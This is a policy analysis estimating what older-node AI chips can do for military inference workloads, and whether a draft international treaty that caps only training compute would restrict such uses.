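Ten thousand V100s, which are 12 nm chips, could summarise about 9 million foreign documents a day, or answer routine questions for a staff of 100,000. The same chips could run only about 5,600 AI agents at once, each writing about as fast as a person reads. A shortage of chips also worsens results, because models solve more problems when they can reason for longer or try again.

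### A million documents a day

Suppose an intelligence service collects a million foreign documents a day, each 1,000 tokens long (about 750 words), and wants a 100-token English summary of each. People reading 250 words a minute would need 50,000 hours just to read one day's documents. The service has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one pod like the one Cao and colleagues built, with 128 V100s with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

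In theory, one pod is enough. Reading a billion tokens takes 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 8 hours if the chips run at 30 per cent of their peak speed. If each chain of sixteen chips then handles about 320 documents at once and reads its memory at half the rated speed, the pod writes 7,800 tokens per second and finishes the summaries in 3.5 hours.

The measured speed is much lower. In Cao and colleagues' reading test, which had almost the same mix of input and output as this job, the rate for a pod was 1,512 tokens per second. That rate covers both reading and writing, and the job has 1.1 billion tokens:

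(1.1 × 10⁹) ÷ 1,512 ≈ 730,000 seconds, or 8.4 days

The service would therefore need 8.4 pods, or about 1,080 V100s. (If the rate covered only the tokens the model writes, which is unlikely, one pod would finish in 18 hours.) One server with eight H100s would take about 15 hours.

| Assumptions | V100s needed |
|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model at the measured rate | 1,080 |
| Same, with all the work done in 8 hours | 3,200 |
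| Same, with full 1,000-token translations instead of summaries | 1,200–2,000 |
| Same job over 24 hours, with the better software assumed above | 62 |
| Better software, on 28 nm chips with half the arithmetic speed and the same memory | 105 |
| 8-billion-parameter model at the measured rate | 8 |

Software affects the number of chips needed more than any other factor, changing it 17-fold by itself. It also explains most of the small model's advantage, because the V100s ran at about 22 per cent of their peak with the small model and 1 per cent with the large one. If the software were equally good for both, the large model would need only about nine times as many chips as the small one.

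The job is cheap even at the measured rate. Nine pods would cost about $200,000 at March 2026 prices, and the electricity $220 to $1,100 a day at American prices. Search takes still less computing. It usually works by converting each document into a list of numbers with a small model, then looking for lists similar to the query's. With a 300-million-parameter model, one V100 working at 22 per cent of its peak could convert the day's documents in about six hours.

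### Agents that work for hours

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, and before each one it reads its instructions, its notes and the results of the last step. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that agents read 25,000 or 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 they write, and that users expect at least 35 tokens per second. A chain of single V100s can't reach that speed, because it can give each user of this model at most about 6 tokens per second. Dividing the pod's 1,512 tokens per second by 35 gives 43 agents, but that figure ignores both this limit and the tokens the agents read.

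A better estimate uses the lower speed and the 25,000-token input. Suppose that nine tenths of the input is text the agent has seen before, which the software keeps in memory. The agent then reads 2.5 new tokens for each one it writes, and at 6 written tokens per second it takes up 21 tokens per second of the pod's capacity:

1,512 ÷ (6 × 3.5) = 72 agents

Five thousand agents would need about 70 pods, or nearly 9,000 V100s. Each agent would take almost two days to write a million tokens. Electricity would cost less than $2 per agent per day even if every chip ran at full power, so time would limit the owner far more than money.

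The number of agents a pod can run depends most on the share of their text that the software keeps in memory. If it kept none, a pod could run only about 10 agents. But with this model, 25,000 tokens take up 8.2 gigabytes, so a pod has room for 112 agents with that much text each, and only 16 with 128,000 tokens each. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations force operators to move some of this data to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives. Cao and colleagues' pod has 4 terabytes of server memory, over four times the space left on its V100s. The software could move an agent's data there whenever the agent was waiting for a command to finish.

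An owner could also make each agent faster. Storing the weights in 4 bits would leave room for about 200 agents per pod and raise each agent's maximum speed to nearly 20 tokens per second. Splitting layers across chips would also increase speed if the links between them were fast. But running agents faster reduces total output. In a simple version of Epoch AI's model of inference costs, the fastest possible setup uses about three times as much chip time per token as the most efficient one.

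### Ten thousand chips, or a hundred thousand

Both jobs divide easily among separate pods, so output should grow in proportion to the number of chips. The power figures below assume 300 watts per chip plus 20 per cent for cooling.

| | 128 V100s | 10,000 V100s | 100,000 V100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents per day, measured rate | 120,000 | 9 million | 93 million |
| Documents per day, better software | 2 million | 160 million | 1.6 billion |
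| Agents at 6 tokens per second | 72 | 5,600 | 56,000 |
| H100-equivalents (16-bit arithmetic) | 16 | 1,260 | 12,600 |
| Power | 46 kW | 3.6 MW | 36 MW |

Even 100,000 V100s would be a very small fleet by current standards. They would make up less than a thousandth of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, which Anthropic uses, has roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which works out to the equivalent of 100,000 V100s about every 14 hours. China has received about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and a tenth of 15 million H100-equivalents is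 more than 100 times the V100 fleet.

H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, also compares chips on memory and the links between them. By memory bandwidth, 100,000 V100s equal about 27,000 H100s, a better result for the old chips than arithmetic alone gives. But based on Cao and colleagues' measurements with the large model, they equal only about 500 to 4,200 H100s, depending on the test.

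Older chips compare even worse with the newest hardware. Epoch AI estimates that one rack of 72 GB200s can generate about 400,000 tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, while processing eight input tokens for each one it generates. The 56,000 agents on 100,000 V100s would together generate about 340,000 tokens per second. Part of the gap arises because Kimi uses only some of its parameters for each token, and better software would narrow it. But Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025.

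Li and Bye (2026) calculate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient model. An opponent with a thousandth of that capacity would have over 30 times as many agents as the owner of 100,000 V100s, and the opponent's agents would probably be faster.

### Staff assistants and satellite images

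A staff assistant that answers questions needs far fewer chips than one that carries out tasks. If 100,000 people each ask for twenty 1,000-token answers a day, all within eight working hours, they would need about 4,300 V100s at the measured rate. Each answer would take about two and a half minutes to write. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, with its 1.7 million users, would need about 73,000 V100s at the same level of use.

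Agents need far more chips than chatbots. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees use about a million output tokens per person per day, much of it presumably for coding agents. If the same 100,000 staff used agents that heavily, they would need about 340,000 V100s. An army with 10,000 V100s could give all of them a chatbot and perhaps 3,000 of them an agent.

Analysing satellite images of a whole country takes very few chips. Suppose satellites photograph 10 million square kilometres a day, a little more than the area of China, at half a metre per pixel. The images would divide into about 98 million squares of 640 × 640 pixels. The small YOLOv5 detector takes 16.5 billion operations per square, or 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the day's images. Two V100s could do this in a day at 8 per cent of their peak, the share they seem to reach when training the same detector. The largest standard YOLOv5 would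 need about 23 V100s. Few countries' satellites could photograph that much area in a day, so satellites are probably a tighter limit than chips.

Live video takes more chips. Running the small detector on 10,000 feeds at 30 frames per second would take about 500 V100s, and the largest detector would take 6,000. A language model that can read images would be more flexible than a detector, since an analyst could ask it about anything in the picture. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 650 V100s to process the daily satellite pictures if it turned each square into 1,000 tokens. These figures are all calculations and leave out the work of storing and moving the images.

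### What more computing buys

A model with the same weights does better work when it has more computing to spend. It can reason at greater length or make several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and twenty give 88 per cent. The second ten attempts add much less than the first ten. An army with a tenth of its rival's chips might get one attempt where the rival gets ten, so its chance of success would be 10 per cent instead of 65. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so extra attempts help less than they do in this calculation.

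Extra attempts help most when it is obvious which one worked. An attacker knows when it has broken into a server, but a commander who gets ten different assessments of an enemy's plans may have no way to choose among them.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leading models benefit from larger token budgets, which count every token a model reads or writes. The researchers, most of them at AISI, let the models use far more tokens than usual and submit answers repeatedly.

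| Test | Increase in budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points |

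The gains vary widely, partly because the usual budgets for software engineering are already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems and differs a lot between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any submitted answer was right, even when the model could not tell which one it was. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the tests, so someone who needs one reliable answer would get less from the extra tokens than the table suggests.

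Extra computing improves results more consistently on cyber tasks. On 71 short hacking exercises, the scores of all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still rising at 50 million tokens. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, the scores of three of five models were still rising at 100 million. Newer models also scored higher with large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably. A state that downloads a better model may therefore want more chips.

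Slow chips make such budgets hard to use. If an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, a 50-million-token attempt includes about 1.9 million written tokens. Writing them takes 15 hours at 35 tokens per second and nearly four days at 6. A defender has much longer to notice the slower attack, and the vulnerability may be gone before the attack finishes.

Running many slow agents side by side only partly makes up for their slowness. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a fixed budget among several attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the model's environment changes as it acts. Breaking into a network is the second kind of task, because each step depends on the results of the last.

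For smaller models and simpler problems, old chips can often generate as many reasoning tokens as are useful. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems of graded difficulty and found that a 32-billion-parameter R1 model gained 3.2 per cent from each 500 tokens early on but got worse beyond about 12,000. The decline may be partly artificial, because the researchers made the model continue whenever it tried to stop. Easy problems needed about 1,500 tokens and hard ones about 8,000. A chain of V100s running a model of this size could generate 8,000 tokens in under ten minutes.

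Using more tokens also can't make up for a bad strategy. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents assigned to improve another model by training it. On school mathematics, about 90 per cent of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added only 2.1 points. On harder tasks, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their original strategy when they needed a different one.

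An owner of old chips can also trade computing for quality by running a smaller model for longer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning if the extra computing is used well, though this depends on the task and on how the software searches for and checks answers. An 8-billion-parameter model does about a ninth as much arithmetic per token as a 70-billion-parameter one, so it can make about nine attempts with the same amount of arithmetic. This is probably worthwhile for writing short programs that a computer can test, but not for judging intelligence reports.

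### Grading the workloads

Very large mixture-of-experts models and AI-run research are the hardest cases for old chips. A trillion-parameter model takes up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it needs at least 32 V100s with 16 gigabytes each, and more to leave memory for conversations. These chips could serve a few users at a tolerable speed, but they would not have enough memory for the batches needed to serve thousands efficiently.

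AI-run research needs chips both for the agents and for the experiments they design, many of which are training runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, a fixed stock of old chips would soon be too small to compete.

Making 100,000 chips of the V100's size would take around 1,700 wafers if every die worked, which is a small order for a large factory. The chips would also need 400,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which are much harder to get.

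The table grades stocks of up to 100,000 chips made at 12 to 16 nm. "Adequate" means the chips pass all four tests, and "marginal" means they do the job slowly or for few users. An asterisk marks a grade based on extrapolation. Any grade for 28 nm chips would also be based on extrapolation.

| Workload | Fits in memory | Answers in time | Affordable | Enough chips | Grade and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
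| On-board vision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adequate: a 16 nm module is fast enough for a small detector |
| Translation and search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adequate: about 1,080 V100s can summarise a million documents a day |
| Decision support for a staff | Yes | Minutes per answer | Yes | For questions only | Adequate for questions*, inadequate for giving everyone an agent* |
| Image analysis at national scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adequate*: detectors need little arithmetic per picture |
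| Cyber agents | Yes | Days per attempt | Yes | For thousands of agents | Marginal*: long attempts work better, and old chips make them slow |
| Very large mixture-of-experts models | Across dozens of chips | For a few users | Yes | For a few users per copy | Marginal*: the weights leave little memory for large batches |
| AI-run research | Yes | No | Doubtful | No | Inadequate*: agents and experiments compete for the same slow chips |

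## What does a treaty that limits only training leave open?

A treaty that limits only training leaves armed forces free to run existing models and to fine-tune them in most of the ways they would likely want. Under the most detailed public draft, an army with older chips could keep using AI to translate documents, guide drones and look for ways into networks, as long as it registered its larger clusters. But the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, and military AI is a side issue. Governments could add rules on running models, but most would cost much more than a training cap and would still miss a few dozen old chips running a downloaded model.

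### The most detailed draft

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, published a full treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe.

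The draft has three limits on training, counted in FLOP:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a government has to report a training run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China have to approve it.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may give a finished model further training. This covers any training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train any model, apart from exceptions that the treaty's technical body approves, for example for medical technology.

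By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using those models, but they set the 10²³ FLOP limit to prevent large modifications to them.

The approval process may deter an army more than the limits themselves. Anyone who wants to train above 10²² FLOP has to hand over the training code and give inspectors supervised access to all the data. A shorter version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, on the website of a 2025 book about superintelligence, is more lenient: if the treaty's agency doesn't respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead.

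The draft also covers hardware. Any cluster with more arithmetic speed or more memory than 16 H100s has to be in a declared facility, where inspectors check that nobody is using it for forbidden training. If they can't check, the owner has to switch the chips off. Factories have to account for each new AI chip until it reaches such a facility. The draft defines "advanced" chips as those made at 28 nm or better, and treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. On a literal reading, an AI chip made at 40 nm would not count as an AI chip. This matters because some Chinese designers can now order little from TSMC except 28 and 40 nm chips.

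Scher and colleagues would let the owner of a registered cluster run any existing model on it, because controls on inference would be more invasive and because they judged that the models of August 2025 did not obviously need them. They add that governments would have to control both training and inference if a model already exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, or that can do much of the work of AI research.

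### How the limits apply to older chips

The 128 used V100s that Cao and colleagues assembled would narrowly exceed the draft's threshold for a large cluster. These 12 nm chips have a combined peak of 16,000 TFLOPS, and the threshold is 15,824. The table shows how long V100s running at 30 per cent of their peak would take to reach each training limit.

| Training limit | 40 V100s | 128 V100s | 10,000 V100s |
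|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 77 days | 24 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2 years | 8 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 years | 6.6 years | 31 days |

Ordinary fine-tuning stays far below all three limits. Fully fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes less than 0.5 per cent of 10²² FLOP. An army could train that model on 24 billion tokens without telling anyone. That is over 200 times as much text as Park and colleagues kept from public US military documents.

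Reinforcement learning is the main exception. DeepSeek's training of R1 and R1-Zero took between 0.5 and 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, if its chips ran at 10 to 30 per cent of their peak, so the 10²³ limit might have prevented it. However, much of that computing was used to generate the model's attempts, which is inference. The draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether computing used for the attempts counts towards the limit. If it doesn't, a developer could do several times as much reinforcement learning within the limit.

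For older chips, the memory limit on clusters is much stricter than the arithmetic limit. The next table gives the largest number of chips an owner could keep together without registering them under each limit alone. It assumes that inspectors count ordinary memory on a card as well as HBM.

| Chip | Process | Arithmetic limit | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm family | 16 | 16 |
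| Nvidia V100, 32 GB | 12 nm | 126 | 40 |
| Nvidia V100, 16 GB | 12 nm | 126 | 80 |
| Groq's first chip | 14 nm | 42 | 5,565 |
| Google's first TPU | 28 nm | 344 | 160 |
| Skymizer card with eight HTX-301 chips | 28 nm | 545 | 2 |

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is close to the size of the largest open models. At 4 bits per weight, Qwen 3.8 would just fit in an unregistered cluster, with little memory left for conversations, while Kimi K3 would not fit. Groq's design stores weights only on the processors, so a cluster of its chips would reach the arithmetic limit well before the memory limit. Forty-two of them hold less than 10 gigabytes, far too little for a 70-billion-parameter model. But two Skymizer cards could each hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per weight without registration.

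Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to stop people from training a model across many small clusters, so its effect on inference is a by-product. *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It website leaves out the memory limit and counts only arithmetic. Under that version, an owner could keep hundreds of Skymizer cards unregistered.

Even small clusters are useful. Eighty 16-gigabyte V100s could summarise about 74,000 documents a day at the speed Cao and colleagues measured, or more than a million with better software. The draft forbids governments from splitting up a large cluster to avoid registration, but clusters can process documents without being connected to each other, so inspectors would have trouble proving that several small clusters were really one.

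### The argument that a training cap misses military AI

The argument has three premises:

1. Armed forces benefit from AI mainly by running models, usually ones that someone else trained.
2. Chips made on older nodes can run those models well enough.
3. A cap on training restricts neither running a model nor ordinary fine-tuning.

If all three are true, a country can obey the treaty and keep most of the military AI it has.

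Public evidence supports the claim that armies benefit mainly from running models. None of the armed forces whose AI use is well documented pre-trained its own large language model. But a training cap still limits military AI by preventing future gains, because armies depend on somebody training better models. For example, a treaty that had stopped training after GPT-5.6 Sol would have denied attackers the OpenAI models that later broke into AISI's hardest test network.

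The claim about older chips is only partly true. Chips made at 12 to 16 nm are adequate for drone guidance, translation and answering staff questions, marginal for long cyberattacks, and inadequate for running AI research. Nearly all the evidence on 28 nm chips comes from calculations.

The draft's training cap does not restrict running or fine-tuning models, but other rules in the draft affect older chips. An army with 10,000 V100s would have to declare them and accept some form of foreign inspection. The draft also restricts research into more efficient AI chips. That could matter more for older nodes than the training cap does, because better design can greatly improve efficiency without a newer process. IBM's NorthPole, for example, is far more efficient than the V100, though both use a 12 nm process. A country that signed the draft could keep making its existing designs but would need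 permission to develop a better one, and might not get it.

Much of today's military AI would therefore survive the treaty. Whether this makes the treaty a failure depends on its purpose.

### Is military AI the treaty's problem?

Defenders of the draft can reply that its target is superintelligence, and the text supports them. The parties promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, but they make no promise to limit AI in weapons, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. An army that translates intercepted messages on V100s does not undermine the aim of preventing superintelligence. Older chips are also too slow to run much AI research, which is the use of inference that most worries Scher and colleagues.

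This reply is convincing about the treaty's purpose but less so about its chances of being adopted. Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to join only if the agreement suits their national security. Even if two countries have the same model when training stops, the one with more chips can run more copies for longer. China has received about a tenth of the world's AI computing power since 2022, so it might think a freeze on training would give the United States a permanent advantage in inference. The draft treaty would let the two governments limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit's stated purpose is to keep anyone from building up the capacity for a sudden dash to superintelligence, but it could also slow a race to buy chips for inference.

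The reply also depends on existing models staying safe to run, but the judgement that they are safe is now more than a year old. A model that can break into a hardened company network for $168 is much closer to causing a catastrophe in the draft's sense than the models of August 2025 were, though the break-in itself would not be one. OpenAI's researchers increasingly rely on coding agents, which is relevant to the condition about AI research. Once open models have similar hacking skills, perhaps by the middle of 2027, no agreement could reliably control who runs them.

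Better training methods would also make older chips more relevant to superintelligence itself. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Unless the treaty's research ban slowed this, inspectors would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate to keep it equally strict. After two years, the limit would be below 2 H100s, which works out to about 14 V100s.

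### Would free use discourage secret factories?

Another defence is that letting countries run models gives them a reason to cooperate. A country that signs the draft can own, make and use AI chips as long as inspectors can see that it isn't training anything forbidden, which Scher and colleagues describe as an incentive to join. A country that only wants to run models would then gain little by paying for a secret factory, since it could lawfully have the chips.

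This is plausible for most countries, but much less plausible for a country that wants to hide the size of its military computing or fears that inspectors will pass on its secrets. The draft's lighter checks for sensitive sites should help, although Scher and colleagues concede that other countries may find them unfair.

The United States and China could also each block surprise inspections of their own sites. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, and at first the two countries are its only members. The draft relies on both countries' intelligence services to make up for this weakness in enforcement.

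Older chips would at least be easier to find than newer ones with the same arithmetic speed, because they use more power. A hidden site with 10,000 V100s would draw as much power as about 4,300 H100s but have the arithmetic speed of only 1,260. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

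Allowing unrestricted inference reduces the incentive to build secret factories, but it also leaves countries able to return to training quickly, because chips that run models can also train them. A country with 100,000 V100s, all lawfully registered for inference, could leave the treaty and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days at 30 per cent of peak, if the chips had a fast enough network. The draft requires a country to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters before leaving, but a government that had decided to break the treaty might ignore both rules.

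### Getting more from a model without exceeding the cap

Developers can improve a model in several ways that a training threshold captures poorly or not at all. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this problem in the European Union's AI Act and in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both use thresholds to decide which developers must report and test their models, so exceeding one is legal. The same techniques would also help someone get around a ban on exceeding a threshold.

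Fine-tuning is the simplest gap. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it raises general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it uses 14.4 per cent as much computing as the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it passes 15 per cent, in one run or in total. For DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 15 per cent is 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP is a sixth of that, but it applies to each run, and the text has no clear rule for someone who trains a model ten times in succession. Counting the total would fix this, though inspectors would then need a record of every run.

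Distillation and similar ways of reusing a model can save about nine tenths of the computing, by their estimate. One remedy they propose is a threshold ten times lower for models developed this way. The draft similarly sets its limit for further training at a tenth of its general limit. DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model would still have used less than 2 per cent of that lower limit, and would not have needed approval. Their other remedy is to regulate every distilled model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, whatever the size of the run. This would cover DeepSeek's small models, but inspectors would struggle to find such short runs.

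A developer can also enlarge a small trained model and train only the added parts, which saves 20 to 76 per cent. If the small model is older than the treaty, the draft counts this as further training, so the stricter limit applies.

Extra inference is the hardest of these loopholes to close. Pistillo and Villalobos cite estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can substitute for about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, the gains continue beyond that point. On this estimate, a model trained at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP.

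Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding this extra inference to the training total. A regulator could perhaps apply this rule to a company that sells access to its model, because the company knows how long the model runs on each request. It wouldn't work for a downloaded model, because each owner decides how long to run it and the developer doesn't know what they chose. They also note that hundreds of models are above 10²³ FLOP, which is too many to monitor easily.

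Old chips make this loophole much less convenient. On a chain of V100s, a million-token answer, a thousand times the normal length, takes nearly two days. Running many shorter attempts in parallel would be quicker, but this suits only tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### The H20 and the choice of what to measure

A limit on arithmetic speed can miss a chip that is good at inference, as happened with US export controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed, which kept it mostly outside the rules. But its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3,350. In 2025 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculated that the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the banned H100 at inference, which almost exactly matches the difference in bandwidth. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s,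 worth more than $16 billion.

The government's response was inconsistent. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, according to a company statement in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs*. Fortune (2025) reported that in late July the government signalled it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on some chips more powerful than the H20, such as Nvidia's H200. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), exporters can get a case-by-case review only if a chip is below both a limit on arithmetic performance and a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second.

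A treaty could make the same mistake as the original controls by limiting only arithmetic. An owner could then keep about 106 unregistered H20s, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of sixteen H100s. The draft's memory limit allows only 13, with slightly less bandwidth than sixteen H100s. The memory limit therefore largely serves as a bandwidth limit, although no one designed it to.

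A direct limit on bandwidth would restrict inference better than the arithmetic limit. A limit set at the bandwidth of sixteen H100s would allow about 60 V100s, about half as many as the arithmetic limit allows. But the American rule from January counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the type of memory in HBM stacks and server modules. A treaty that copied that definition would miss Groq's 14 nm chip and IBM's 12 nm NorthPole, which keep their weights in a different type of memory.

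### What it would cost to limit running models

The most direct remedy is a cap on the computing used to run models. Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, which the draft cites, proposes one alongside a cap on training. Such a cap would be hard to set because older chips supply so little of the total computing. If the limit for each data centre were low enough to restrict 100,000 V100s, Amazon's New Carlisle site would have to switch off about 98 per cent of its chips. A limit high enough not to disrupt commercial services would not restrict the V100s.

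Governments could instead regulate what people do with models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list rules a treaty might contain, such as safety tests before a company deploys a model widely, a halt to deployment while the risks are unmanageable, and limits on powerful models specialised for military purposes. They suggest that a military limit could restrict the data that goes into a model, such as data about weapons. But they note that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses, which would escape their verification system.

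Baker and colleagues' methods for checking compliance are designed for thousands of high-end chips working for months. Even 10,000 V100s would be near the bottom of that range. Some of the methods are also poorly suited to old chips. One uses security features inside the chip to record its activity, but Nvidia first offered the necessary protection with the H100. On V100s, inspectors would need external devices that tap the network or measure power use, and Baker and colleagues think power measurements would probably miss small jobs. They also say the technical methods need much more research before anyone can rely on them against a determined government.

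Monitoring inference directly is harder still. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors would have to know about and watch every copy of a model. They have no realistic way to do this for a model that anyone has been able to download. In a military data centre, they would also have to read requests and answers that may contain war plans. Checking that nobody is training a new model is much less intrusive, because inspectors don't need to read what the chips produce.

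To separate training from inference without inspecting workloads, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips but restricting the connections between groups. Text could still get in and out, but the groups couldn't exchange the huge files that large training runs produce. This works better with older chips because, at 30 per cent of peak performance, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by itself in ten months, while 128 V100s would take 6.6 years. It would not stop LoRA fine-tuning, since two V100s can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model with no outside connection.

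Cloud services are easier to control than models that users run on their own chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining training thresholds with checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud and limits on what and how much they may ask. Someone trying to misuse a closed model would then face several barriers, but an army running a downloaded model on its own chips would face none of them. The proposal is therefore useful against customers who rent AI, but it would push armed forces that expect restrictions towards owning their hardware.

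Protecting weights better would do more, though only for models that are still private. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure, closely monitored data centre. Inspectors would then have a few places to watch instead of an unknown number. But companies would have to stop publishing their best models, which would hurt researchers and small businesses that rely on them. Companies would also need much stronger security against foreign intelligence services. The draft has no rule against publishing the weights of an existing model, so a company could lawfully release its best one the day after the treaty took effect. A rule against that would be simple to write and fairly easy to check, since publication is visible. It would also keep the models that can break into hardened networks away from anyone who couldn't steal them.

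The remaining option is to monitor older factories. The draft's system for tracking new chips depends on a narrow supply chain. A handful of TSMC factories make most AI chips, using 5 nm processes, and two or three companies make most HBM. Inspectors could recognise the chips by their large amounts of HBM and their matrix-multiplication circuits. At 28 nm, many more factories can make the processor, and a design like Skymizer's uses ordinary server memory instead of HBM. Inspectors could still look for the multiplication circuits, but they would have to examine chip designs at factories that mostly make parts for cars and appliances.

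The task would be daunting, since even an order for 100,000 large chips would be a small part of a big factory's monthly output. Manufacturers would have to show foreign inspectors their customers' designs, and China, as a major producer of legacy chips, would bear much of the burden. Monitoring HBM and the equipment for bonding memory to processors would cost less and would catch the older-node designs that generate text fastest for many users. It would miss chips that use ordinary memory or memory on the processor, as well as V100s that already exist.

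The most cost-effective ways to restrain military AI on older chips are probably to ban publication of the strongest models, limit clusters by memory as well as arithmetic speed, and closely track high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Capping inference and inspecting military requests would cost far more, and governments would be much less likely to accept them.

### What governments are discussing

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risks since at least 2024, when they agreed to restrict AI control over nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note. They took further steps in late 2026, but their announced measures are far more modest than the draft. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for a September meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). ABC News' *China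 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries then agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. They also started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what they agreed to call "super intelligence", with another exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

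These steps resemble the early stages of the path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty. That path starts with joint declarations and verification research, then adds secure communication channels and notice of large training runs, and sets binding limits on training only in its later stages. An incident channel or a dialogue does not limit training or inference.

The agreement closest to a general rule on running models came in November 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a rule applies whatever chip the software runs on, so using mature-node chips would not avoid it. But neither government has explained how it will work, and checking compliance would be difficult. Investigators can sometimes tell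 from the wreckage that a drone had no antenna and chose its own target. But when an officer approves a whole list of software-generated targets within a minute, an outsider has almost no way to know whether a human really made the decision.
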